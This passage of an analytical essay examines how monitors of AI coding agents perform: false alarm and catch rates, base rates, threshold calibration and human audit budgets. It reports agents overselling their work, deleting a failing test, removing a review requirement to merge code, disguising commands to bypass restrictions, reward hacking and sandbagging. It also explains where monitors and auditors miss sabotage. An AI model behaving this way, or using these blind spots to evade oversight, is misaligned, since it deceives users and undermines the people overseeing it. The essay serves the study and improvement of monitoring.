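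Claude Opus 5 judged each session for two kinds of behaviour. The first was overselling, where the agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. The second was what Zhang calls monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review or check without the user's permission, for example by skipping a project's automatic checks when recording a change.

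The judge also marked cases as severe if they were flagrant or seriously harmful. Skipping the checks on a change that people would still review did not count as severe. In one severe case, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its change into the main version of a project, so it removed the requirement, merged the change and put the requirement back.

A further label, "tough call", was for sessions where repeated judgements would split about evenly. This is more informative than a forced yes or no because it separates doubtful cases from clear ones. While developing the judge's instructions, the team also had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge each severe verdict. The model wrote the best argument that the behaviour had not occurred, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

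| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of about 2% therefore applies only to the public sessions. Transluce's own developers, working with coding agents on their own projects, produced almost no severe cases under the same instructions. Even in the public sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Many sessions had no such rules to evade. Puzzles have none either, so a test on puzzles would be almost no help in estimating how often this kind of monitor raises an alert in a project with strict procedures.

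It is unclear how many of these verdicts were wrong. Agents that skipped tests often said the failures were old or unrelated to their change, but they rarely checked. The judge could not check either, because it had the record of the session but not the full codebase. In some sessions the user saw what the agent had done and carried on, which might have been consent. For a monitor meant to catch sabotage, most of the severe cases are probably false alarms, since the agents usually seemed to be rushing to finish their assigned task.

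The share of all sessions that a monitor flags is its alert rate. It combines correct flags with false alarms:

*A* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Here *A* is the alert rate, *b* the base rate of misconduct, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Real traffic gives a value only for *A*. But because *bc* cannot be negative, *f* is at most *A*/(1 − *b*), so when misconduct is rare, the false alarm rate cannot be much higher than the alert rate.

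Suppose, for instance, that a monitor raises 1,000 alerts in 10 million sessions, an alert rate of 0.01%.

| Correct alerts | False alarms | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.010% | 0% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.005% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

All three rows fit the same alert rate. The false alarm rate is tiny in every row, which is good for auditors, but none of the rows shows whether the monitor works. The 500 correct alerts in the second row could be all the cases of misconduct, or 1% of 50,000 cases. A company may also have raised the alert threshold until its reviewers could keep up, in which case a low alert rate mostly reflects the size of the review team.

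If human reviewers read all 1,000 alerts and sort them correctly, they can get a good estimate of the false alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of sessions, provided that nearly all sessions are honest. To estimate the catch rate, they would also have to look for misconduct in sessions that the monitor did not flag.

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding agent traffic, including the agents' reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had found agents disguising commands to get past restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI had detected no sabotage. As far as anyone knew, then, all of the monitor's alerts were false alarms if it was judged as a sabotage detector, even though some were plainly useful.

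Labelling a set of runs first can avoid some of this uncertainty. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, had reviewers label runs from its own software and research tasks for misconduct. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) then gave labelled runs to several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

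The 5% false alarm rate here was set to make the monitors comparable, so it doesn't measure how suspicious honest work looks. If the rate carried over to *SWE-chat* and all of its almost 18,000 sessions were honest, the monitors would needlessly send about 900 of them to auditors. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

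Even the second use depends on knowing the false alarm rate for the work in question. Solving the equation above for the base rate gives

*b* = (*A* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

With an alert rate of 7%, a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the estimated base rate of misconduct is 2.7%. If honest work in the new setting looks slightly stranger and the false alarm rate there is 6%, the estimate falls to 1.4%. At 7% it falls to zero, and every alert is a false alarm.

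### One monitor on short tasks and long ones

Unlike the earlier tests, *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave the same monitors both honest puzzles and honest repository tasks, although it was mainly a study of cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 used one prompt to monitor work on puzzles from LiveCodeBench and repository tasks from SWE-bench. Each task had a solvable version and an impossible one, which an agent could pass only by cheating. The solvable versions produced 550 passing runs on puzzles and 2,300 on repository tasks.

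These are an imperfect comparison because not all the passing runs were honest. The researchers read some of the flagged runs on solvable tasks and found real cheating in most of them, such as edited tests or code written for one particular test. The share of runs flagged is therefore only an upper limit on the false alarm rate, and that limit could be closer to the true rate for one kind of task than for the other. Suppose a monitor flagged 5% of runs on both. If 20% of the flags on puzzles and 80% of the flags on repository tasks were correct, the false alarm rates would be about 4% on puzzles and 1% on repository tasks. If those shares were reversed, the rates would be about 1% on puzzles and 4% on repository tasks.

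The catch rates are easier to interpret, because every pass on an impossible task is cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of this cheating on puzzles and 42% to 50% on repository tasks. Both monitors are now old, but they and their prompt were the same in both settings, so the longer repository tasks made cheating harder to recognise.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing six models on 5,021 items from a combined set of public collections of reward hacking and honest work. All six models used one prompt and a threshold of 50 out of 100. False alarm rates over all items ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

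Five of the six models read items from every source, which fall into two groups. One group has mostly short, self-contained tasks and the other has long runs in which agents use tools. The published false alarm rates cover both groups together, but the other results are enough to separate them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of honest items that the monitor leaves alone, so *B* = (*c* + 1 − *f*)/2. Comparing the two groups gives

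*f*<sub>long</sub> − *f*<sub>short</sub> = 2(*B*<sub>short</sub> − *B*<sub>long</sub>) − (*c*<sub>short</sub> − *c*<sub>long</sub>).

Qwen 3.5 Flash's balanced accuracy was 16.1 points lower on the long runs and its catch rate was 24.7 points lower, so its false alarm rate must have been 2 × 16.1 − 24.7 = 7.5 points higher. Combining such differences with the overall rates and the number of honest items in each group gives approximate false alarm rates for all five monitors.

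| Monitor | False alarm rate, short tasks | False alarm rate, long runs | Fall in catch rate on long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 2% | 10% | 25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2% | 1% | 28 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 3% | 26 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 4% | 28 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42% | 7% | 15 points |

Only one of the five monitors flagged more of the honest work when it was longer. This counts against the expectation that long agent runs always produce more false alarms, but it is hard to judge how strongly, because the two groups differ in much more than length. The short tasks include literary questions and an arithmetic game as well as code. Many of them tell the agent exactly how it will be scored, which could make an honest answer look like an attempt to please the scorer and may partly explain GPT-5 Nano's 42%. Among the long runs, the honest examples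 from METR were ones that reviewers had labelled entirely normal, so odd but harmless runs were missing. Quan and colleagues also left out everything above 32,000 tokens (units of text, each a little shorter than a word), which removed about the longest quarter of the METR runs.

The catch rate, by contrast, fell for all five monitors, as it did in *ImpossibleBench*. A team that saw only the false alarm rates might be pleased with four of these monitors on long runs and not notice that they had become less sensitive. To recover the lost catches, it would have to lower the threshold, which would raise the false alarm rate. A team therefore needs to measure both rates on the same kind of work and set the threshold for that work.

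Comparing separate studies is much less reliable than either of these tests, because almost everything changes from one to the next.

| Source | Honest work | What the monitor looks for | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kezendirane, first study | 35 failures by a small agent on order records | Manipulation of a score | 0% to 57%, depending on monitor and prompt |
| Kezendirane, later study | 275 failures and successes by a smaller agent | Manipulation of a score | 28% with the 8B monitor and the two-question prompt |
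| Ghosh | 202 passes on puzzles | Cheating on tests | 2.5% |
| Set of 550 runs | Screened runs on system administration tasks | Sabotage | 2.4% to 31.5%, depending on monitor |
| Quan and colleagues | About 2,450 items, mostly short tasks | Reward hacking | 2.2% to 35.3%, depending on monitor |

Ghosh's 2.5% false alarm rate on puzzles cannot be usefully compared with the rates on system administration, because the monitors, prompts, agents and kinds of misconduct being looked for all differ. One set of runs also contains only passes, while the other had its most suspicious runs removed. Comparing Ghosh's rate with Kimi K3's 2.4% would suggest that honest work raises no more false alarms outside puzzles, while comparing it with GPT-5.6 Luna's 31.5% would suggest a twelvefold increase.

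A fair test would use the same agent, the same monitor and the same rule for which runs to keep on both kinds of task, with honest instructions throughout. It would also need to be larger than most of these. Researchers would need about 1,100 honest runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. A test with 35 honest runs, or even 202, could easily miss that rise, which would be enough to double the auditors' workload.

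## Setting a threshold when honest code looks worse

When a monitor scores honest work higher than a team expected, the harm from keeping or raising the threshold depends on how rare sabotage is, how the scores for honest work have changed, and whether the scores for malicious work have changed too.

### Precision and the base rate

With a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, a monitor flags a share *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* of all changes. Only the *bc* part is malicious, so precision is

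P(malicious | flagged) = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to work with as odds, meaning the number of malicious changes for each honest one:

odds after a flag = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *c*/*f*.

If a monitor catches 75% of malicious work and flags 1% of honest work, a flag multiplies the odds that the work is malicious by 75. Starting odds of 1 to 10 become 7.5 to 1, so most flags are correct, but starting odds of 1 to 10,000 become about 1 to 133, so nearly all flags are false alarms.

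Published precision figures often assume that misconduct is common. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, describes a language model that caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Its precision was 60% on a test where 8.1% of the runs were bad. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.17%, or one correct flag in about 590. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also reports precision at a base rate of 8%. It uses the share of user requests that are malicious as the closest available substitute, and acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate. Nobody knows the true rate of sabotage by coding agents, but OpenAI had found none in its internal traffic by March 2026, so 8% is almost certainly far too high.

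### Axelsson's argument

Researchers who look for attacks on computer networks have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that judges the records in groups of ten makes 100,000 decisions a day.

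| Catch rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | About two-thirds |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Detecting 30% fewer attacks barely changes the precision, but raising the false alarm rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 drastically lowers it. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited mainly by its ability to avoid false alarms, not to recognise attacks. Several detectors of the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this site, though the best came close to the rate it needed.

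Axelsson also noticed a weakness in the largest test of these detectors, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, had sponsored. When the testers introduced new attacks, catch rates fell sharply but false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the kind of harmless traffic. A test of code monitors has the same weakness if it uses many kinds of backdoor but takes all its honest code from puzzles.

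*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) repeats the argument with more recent error rates. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

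This total is so large partly because Erbacher counts single packets. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole sessions.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Suppose a team can audit 1,000 of every 100,000 changes, and ten of the 100,000 are malicious. If the auditors chose changes at random, they would find, on average, one malicious change in every ten batches of 100,000. With a monitor that catches 75% of malicious changes and flags 1% of honest ones, they would find seven or eight in each batch, even though more than 99% of the changes they read would be honest. The danger comes when the monitor raises more false alarms than the team can audit.

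### A worked example with bell curves

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor scores 100,000 changes, of which 10 are malicious, and the team can audit about 1,000. The scores follow normal distributions (bell curves), and *Z* is a value from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (spread) of 1.

The team first tests the monitor on puzzles. Honest solutions have a mean score of 0 and malicious ones a mean of 3, both with a spread of 1. The budget allows a false alarm rate of 1%. Since P(*Z* > 2.33) = 1%, the threshold is 2.33. A malicious solution has to score higher than 2.33 to be caught, so the catch rate is

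P(*Z* > (2.33 − 3)/1) = P(*Z* > −0.67) = 75%.

The monitor flags about 1,000 honest solutions and 7.5 malicious ones on average, so its precision is 7.5/1,007.5, or 0.74%.

The team then uses the monitor on repository tasks, where honest scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.5 because the tasks are larger and vaguer and build on old code. Malicious scores stay the same for now. With the old threshold, the false alarm rate becomes

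P(*Z* > (2.33 − 1)/1.5) = P(*Z* > 0.88) = 18.8%.

That is about 18,800 honest changes, but the team can read only 1,000. If the auditors picked 1,000 flagged changes at random, they would find 0.4 malicious ones on average.

It is better to raise the threshold until only 1% of honest repository changes score above it, which happens at 1 + 2.33 × 1.5 = 4.49. But few malicious changes score that high:

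P(*Z* > (4.49 − 3)/1) = P(*Z* > 1.49) = 7%.

The catch rate has fallen from 75% to 7%, although the attacks have not changed.

Malicious scores may also shift, however. If they rise to a mean of 4 and a spread of 1.5, the catch rate at the new threshold is

P(*Z* > (4.49 − 4)/1.5) = P(*Z* > 0.33) = 37%.

| Tasks | Malicious scores | Threshold | Honest changes flagged | Malicious changes caught, out of 10 | Precision |
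|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Mean 3, spread 1 | 2.33 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.74% |
| Repository | Mean 3, spread 1 | 2.33 | 18,800 | 7.5 | 0.04% |
| Repository | Mean 3, spread 1 | 4.49 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.07% |
| Repository | Mean 4, spread 1.5 | 2.33 | 18,800 | 8.7 | 0.05% |
| Repository | Mean 4, spread 1.5 | 4.49 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.37% |

The fourth row could mislead a researcher who kept the old threshold and measured only the catch rate. The monitor would seem to have improved on repository tasks, from 75% to 87%, while flagging almost 19 times as much honest work as the auditors could read.

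### How far malicious scores shift

Let *μ*<sub>h</sub> and *σ*<sub>h</sub> be the mean and spread of honest scores, and *μ*<sub>m</sub> and *σ*<sub>m</sub> those of malicious scores. If the team always sets the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, then

catch rate = P(*Z* < (*μ*<sub>m</sub> − *μ*<sub>h</sub> − 2.33*σ*<sub>h</sub>)/*σ*<sub>m</sub>).

This formula depends on the two means only through their difference. If every score rose by one point, the team could raise the threshold by one point and still catch 75%. In the 37% case, the means are still three points apart, but the spread has grown from 1 to 1.5, so the gap is two spreads instead of three.

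If malicious scores don't change, the wider spread of honest scores lowers the catch rate slightly more than their higher mean does. If only the mean rose, from 0 to 1, the threshold would rise by 1 point and the catch rate would fall to 37%. If only the spread rose, from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would rise by 1.16 points and the catch rate would fall to 31%.

How malicious scores shift depends on how the monitor scores a change. A malicious repository change is usually honest work with a backdoor added. If the backdoor adds three points to the honest work's score, malicious scores shift exactly as honest ones do, and the catch rate is 37%. If the monitor instead scores a change by its most suspicious part, a backdoor that would score 3 in a puzzle still scores about 3 in a repository. The change scores higher only if the honest part looks worse than the backdoor. Counting those cases raises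 the catch rate from 7% to about 8%, though in those cases the monitor may direct the auditor to the wrong lines.

Tests on agents that cheat suggest that malicious scores may not rise as much as honest ones. *ImpossibleBench* reports catch rates about half as high on repository tasks as on puzzles. If scores for cheating had risen with the size of the task, catch rates should have risen too, as in the fourth row of the table. Backdoors may behave differently, but a team has no good reason to assume the 37% case without testing it.

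### Why a threshold fails on a new mix of tasks

Most teams will monitor several kinds of work at once. If a share *w* of honest changes comes from repository tasks and the rest are puzzles, the overall false alarm rate is

*f* = *w* × *f*<sub>repository</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *f*<sub>puzzle</sub>.

At the old threshold of 2.33, the false alarm rate in the invented example is 18.8% for repository tasks and 1% for puzzles. If repository tasks make up 5.6% of the work, the overall rate is 2%, and the auditors have twice as much to read as they would with puzzles alone. At 10% of the work, they have 2.8 times as much. So a threshold can fail because people start to use the agent for different things, even if the monitor, the agent and each kind of task stay the same.

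Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured a failure of this kind in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model break its rules. They chose thresholds that would flag 5% of a set of carefully written, harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. Thresholds based on equally small samples of real prompts did better, so the problem was the kind of prompts used to set the thresholds, not the small number of them.

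Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% but let more attacks through. For a simple detector on the model Llama-2, the average catch rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71%. This is the same trade-off as in the worked example, though less severe.

The results also show that scores can bunch together in a way the bell curves don't capture. For one kind of jailbreak, the catch rate rose from 11% to 100% when the false alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack prompts had nearly identical scores, just below the threshold. The same could happen with an agent that tends to write the same sort of backdoor each time. A small change in honest scores could then determine whether the monitor catches nearly all of its attacks or almost none.

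A threshold can fail on new data even when the mix of tasks seems to stay the same. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a filter that flags an email agent's reply if it copies too much from earlier messages. The honest replies were split equally among four tasks: acknowledging a message, quoting one, paraphrasing one and reusing a template. Xiao chose thresholds at which the filter flagged none of 192 honest replies from either of two models. With differently worded requests and records for the same four tasks, the filter flagged 15 of 192 new replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

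The sample of 192 used only 24 request templates, and replies to the same template tend to be alike, so it was effectively smaller than 192. Dividing the work into broad categories was not enough either. At the filter's default threshold, one model's replies triggered false alarms in none of 48 acknowledgements and all 48 quotations, so the average rate over all tasks matched neither. For coding agents, "repository tasks" may be just as broad a category, since it covers both correcting a spelling mistake and rewriting a login system.

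### Separate thresholds for each kind of task

One remedy is to give each kind of task its own threshold. Suppose the 100,000 changes in the invented example are half puzzles and half repository tasks, with five malicious changes in each half. Suppose also that the scores of malicious changes shift with those of honest changes between the two kinds of task. The team can still audit 1,000 changes.

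| | Puzzle threshold | Repository threshold | Catch rate, puzzles | Catch rate, repository | Catch rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 4.08 | 4.08 | 14% | 48% | 31% |
| Separate thresholds | 2.33 | 4.49 | 75% | 37% | 56% |

With one threshold, nearly all the audits go to honest repository changes, and most malicious puzzle solutions get through. Separate thresholds nearly double the overall catch rate for the same number of audits. But they do this by moving audits to the puzzles, so the catch rate on repository tasks falls from 48% to 37%. If a saboteur would only target repository tasks, separate thresholds make the team less safe. The team should give more of its audits to work where sabotage is more likely or would do more harm, instead of automatically using the same false alarm rate everywhere.

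The main cost is the honest work needed to set each threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum. Suppose a team scores *m* independent honest items and uses the highest score as its threshold. The chance that more than a share *α* of all honest work scores higher is at most (1 − *α*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To keep this chance at or below *δ*, the team needs

*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*).

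Keeping the false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 honest items. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. A team with ten kinds of task and a 1% limit would therefore need almost 3,000 honest items. The items would also have to be independent, and several changes to the same project are not. In one of Gao's own tests, only 23 independent items were available, too few for even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms in that test only because it had no threshold.

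Even with enough items, a threshold can fail if new tasks differ from old ones. Gao also monitored an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. Gao used 100 cases to set thresholds that should have wrongly flagged a safe attempt in at most 10% of cases. On 75 cases with different user tasks, two monitors wrongly flagged a safe attempt in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. If the new cases had been like the old ones, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been below 0.2%.

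Stamp took separation further in the detector for misused Windows programs, training a different model for each of 16 programs. Each model could be retrained without affecting the others. But three programs had no examples of honest use, so Stamp could not measure false alarm rates for them. A team that divides its work into many kinds of task will probably also lack honest examples for the rare ones.

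### Scores ranked against similar honest changes

Instead of comparing each score with a threshold, a team can compare it with the scores of similar honest changes. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses this method to check claims by AI agents that manage energy systems, with six classes of claim. If the new score is *s* and the class has *n* honest scores, the result is

*p* = (1 + number of honest scores that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

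A low *p* means that few honest changes look as suspicious as the new one. If one of 199 honest changes scores at least as high as the new change, *p* is 2/200, or 1%. If the new change is honest and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The chance that *p* is 1% or less is therefore at most 1%, however the scores are distributed.

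In the invented example, a score of 3 would be in the top 0.13% of honest puzzle solutions but only in the top 9% of honest repository changes. Ranking each score against honest code from the same kind of task puts the scores on one scale, so auditors can start with the most unusual changes from any kind of task. The comparison group can also be as narrow as a single project.

Narrow groups may be too small to be useful. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the size of each commit with the averages for its project and its author, and treated anything two standard deviations away as unusual. In four of the infected projects, which had only four or five commits each, their tool flagged nothing and so missed the attack. With the formula above, a team needs at least 99 comparable honest changes before *p* can be as low as 1%.

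That is a third of the 299 that Gao's formula requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the samples of honest work a team might collect, but may fail for a particular sample. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) measures the difference for software that confirms a safety step in videos of surgery. With limits set separately for each group of videos, the system exceeded at least one limit in 19% to 32% of repeated calibrations. A stricter rule gave more assurance for each particular system, but in one comparison the software confirmed only 6 of 62 suitable videos on time, compared with 11 under the weaker rule.

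Ranking and separate thresholds both limit the number of audits. Neither makes a malicious repository change easier to tell from an honest one, so the catch rate on repository tasks alone would still be 7% or 37% at a budget of 1%. To catch more, a team needs better evidence about each change or more audits.

### A second monitor for flagged work

A slower, more expensive monitor can provide better evidence if it reads only what the first one flags. Anthropic's monitor for agents' commands works this way. The second stage gets the same material as the first, but is told to reason carefully instead of leaning towards blocking. The published rates imply that it clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags.

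Suppose a second monitor did equally well in the invented example. The team could keep the old threshold of 2.33, and the second monitor would reduce the 18,800 false alarms to about 890, within the budget. The final catch rate would be 67% if malicious scores had not shifted and 77% if they had, compared with 7% and 37% if the team only raised the threshold.

This estimate is optimistic. The 11% loss was measured on a small sample of commands, not on backdoors in code. The second monitor might also flag the same honest code as the first. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms instead of 95%, about 1,900 would remain and the team would again be over budget. The second monitor would also have to check almost 19,000 changes, compared with 1,000 on puzzles, so it costs more to run as honest code looks worse.

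Giving the monitor more context may help. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the two-stage monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted in test sessions. After engineers gave it more information, such as whether a repository was public, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate for the improved version, so it is unclear whether part of the gain came from flagging more honest work.

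A cheaper monitor sometimes works better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes tests on agents that wrongly claimed to have finished a task. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model did. The classifiers had learned from examples of the same kind of task, and a team may not have such examples for sabotage.

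### A larger budget

More audits always help if the extra auditors are as accurate as the first ones. In the invented example, raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 audits would lower the repository threshold from 4.49 to 4.08. The catch rate would rise from 7% to 14% if malicious scores had not shifted, and from 37% to 48% if they had. The second thousand audits would therefore find at most about one more malicious change.

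Getting back to the 75% that the team measured on puzzles would mean flagging far more honest changes. If malicious scores had shifted, the threshold would have to fall to 2.99, which would flag about 9,200 honest changes. If they had not shifted, it would have to return to 2.33, which would flag about 18,800.

| Remedy on repository tasks | Catch rate if malicious scores don't shift | Catch rate if they do | Honest changes to audit |
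|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold only | 7% | 37% | 1,000 |
| Double the budget | 14% | 48% | 2,000 |
| Second monitor, if as good as Anthropic's | 67% | 77% | About 890, after 18,800 slow readings |
| Enough audits to catch 75% | 75% | 75% | 18,800 if malicious scores don't shift, 9,200 if they do |

A team could also do fewer audits by not acting on every flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for a time before responding to an alarm, because so few users are hackers. For coding agents, a team might wait until the same agent has been flagged twice. If one agent in 10,000 were a saboteur, and each flag multiplied the odds by 75, two independent flags would raise the chance of sabotage from 0.01% to 36%. But an honest agent working on a messy project will often be flagged several times for the same reason, so the second flag would usually raise the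 odds much less. The first flagged change could also already be in use while the team waits for a second flag.

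## What a human auditor can settle

The calculations so far assume that every audit takes the same amount of time and that auditors recognise sabotage whenever they read it. Both assumptions are reasonable for puzzles. But an audit of a repository change can take much longer and still not settle whether the change is sabotage.

### Auditing a puzzle solution and a repository change

A person can audit a flagged puzzle solution by running it alongside a trusted reference program on thousands of generated inputs. One difference on an input the puzzle allows is usually enough to show that the solution is wrong. The computer makes the comparisons, so the auditor hardly needs to understand the program.

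A repository change rarely comes with a complete reference, so the auditor has to learn the surrounding code, work out what the user wanted, and judge whether the odd part has a legitimate purpose.

Whether a patch contains a bug can depend on code outside the patch. In a reader comment under Corbet (2021), *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a reviewer of Linux kernel patches recalls that some researchers blamed him for missing a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. He replied that there was no such bug, because the code that called the function was still holding on to the memory. The researchers were reading the same lines but didn't accept this.

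Working out what the code was required to do can be even harder. This was the case for the patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu could not classify, and for the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which two careful reviews disagreed.

An audit can therefore end in any of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the auditor has to establish | What the team would normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The change is harmful and someone intended the harm | Block it and re-examine the agent's other work |
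| Honest bug | The change breaks a requirement, and nothing points to intent | Fix it |
| Harmless oddity | The odd code has a good reason or no bad effect | Accept it |
| Undecided | Neither the requirement nor the reason is recoverable | Ask the user, or have the change rewritten more plainly |

An auditor can reject a faulty change without knowing whether the agent intended the fault. Intent matters when deciding whether to trust everything else the agent has written, because one proven backdoor would cast doubt on all of it.

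### From flags to hours

A budget counted in flags doesn't account for how long each audit takes. Suppose a puzzle audit takes a person five minutes and a repository audit takes 45. The flag counts come from the invented example, at the raised threshold and at the old one.

| Flags | Time if all are puzzles | Time if all are repository changes | Full-time auditors for the repository changes, if this many flags arrive each week |
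|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 750 hours | 19 |
| 18,800 | 1,567 hours | 14,100 hours | 353 |

According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing each other's code. That is four to six hours of a 40-hour week, so 1,000 repository flags would take up a week's review time for 125 to 188 developers. At the old threshold, it would take 2,350 to 3,525 developers.

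The earlier example let the team audit 1,000 changes of either kind. If the team instead had the 83 hours that 1,000 puzzle audits take, it could audit only 111 repository changes and would have to raise the threshold from 4.49 to about 5.59. The catch rate on repository tasks would fall from 37% to 14% if malicious scores had shifted along with honest ones, or from 7% to about 0.5% if they had not. The longer time per audit would then reduce the catch rate as much as the higher scores do.

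Repository audits will not all take 45 minutes. To finish in that time, an auditor who read only the changed lines would have to read 231 lines an hour for the median SWE-Bench Pro change (173 lines) and 548 lines an hour for the median CropChat change (411 lines). A 2,000-line change would allow 1.35 seconds per line and no time for the surrounding code. If large changes are also more likely to be flagged, the average audit will take longer than a sample of ordinary changes would suggest.

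Checking a change can take almost as long as making it. A kernel contributor, commenting as a reader on Edge (2021), *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, explains that a reviewer has to repeat the analysis that supposedly led to a claimed bug fix in order to verify it. He argues that the project would have made very little progress if everyone in the chain did that.

### How often auditors are right

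Monperrus argues that human review of AI-written code provides no real assurance. In the Microsoft research he cites, reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and what the code was meant to do, and seldom found deep logic faults. He expects reviewers of agents' code to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, because real scrutiny takes too much effort.

This position paper reports no new measurements and concerns routine review. An auditor who has 45 minutes to examine one flagged change, with a stated reason for the flag, should do better than one rushing through a queue. But more time doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors with 90 minutes per case could barely tell honest research from sabotaged research, with an AUROC of 0.59.

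When auditors make mistakes, the share of sabotage a team stops is the monitor's catch rate times the share of flagged sabotage the auditors recognise. If the monitor catches 37% of sabotage and the auditors recognise 80% of that, the team stops about 30%.

Auditors can also raise false alarms, and the base rate affects them just as it affects the monitor. Of the 1,000 or so repository changes that the team audits in the invented example, at most 3.7 are malicious on average. Suppose the auditors recognise 80% of these and wrongly condemn 1% of the honest changes. They will then judge about 13 changes malicious and be wrong about ten of them. Even with auditors who are right about 99% of honest changes, a team that re-examined all of an agent's work after each such verdict would usually be responding to a false alarm.

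### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review later work and note that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

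For an auditor, the rarity that matters is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged changes that are malicious. In the invented example, it was below 1% on puzzles and lower still on repository tasks. Honest code that looks suspicious could therefore both push malicious changes below the threshold and make auditors less alert to those that are still flagged.

Targets this rare can be very hard to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper on the experiment, the detection rate closely tracked the logarithm of an item's frequency. These frequencies are for single kinds of item, and players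 were finding other illegal items throughout. An auditor is in a similar position, since honest bugs turn up regularly and any one kind of backdoor is even rarer than backdoors in general.

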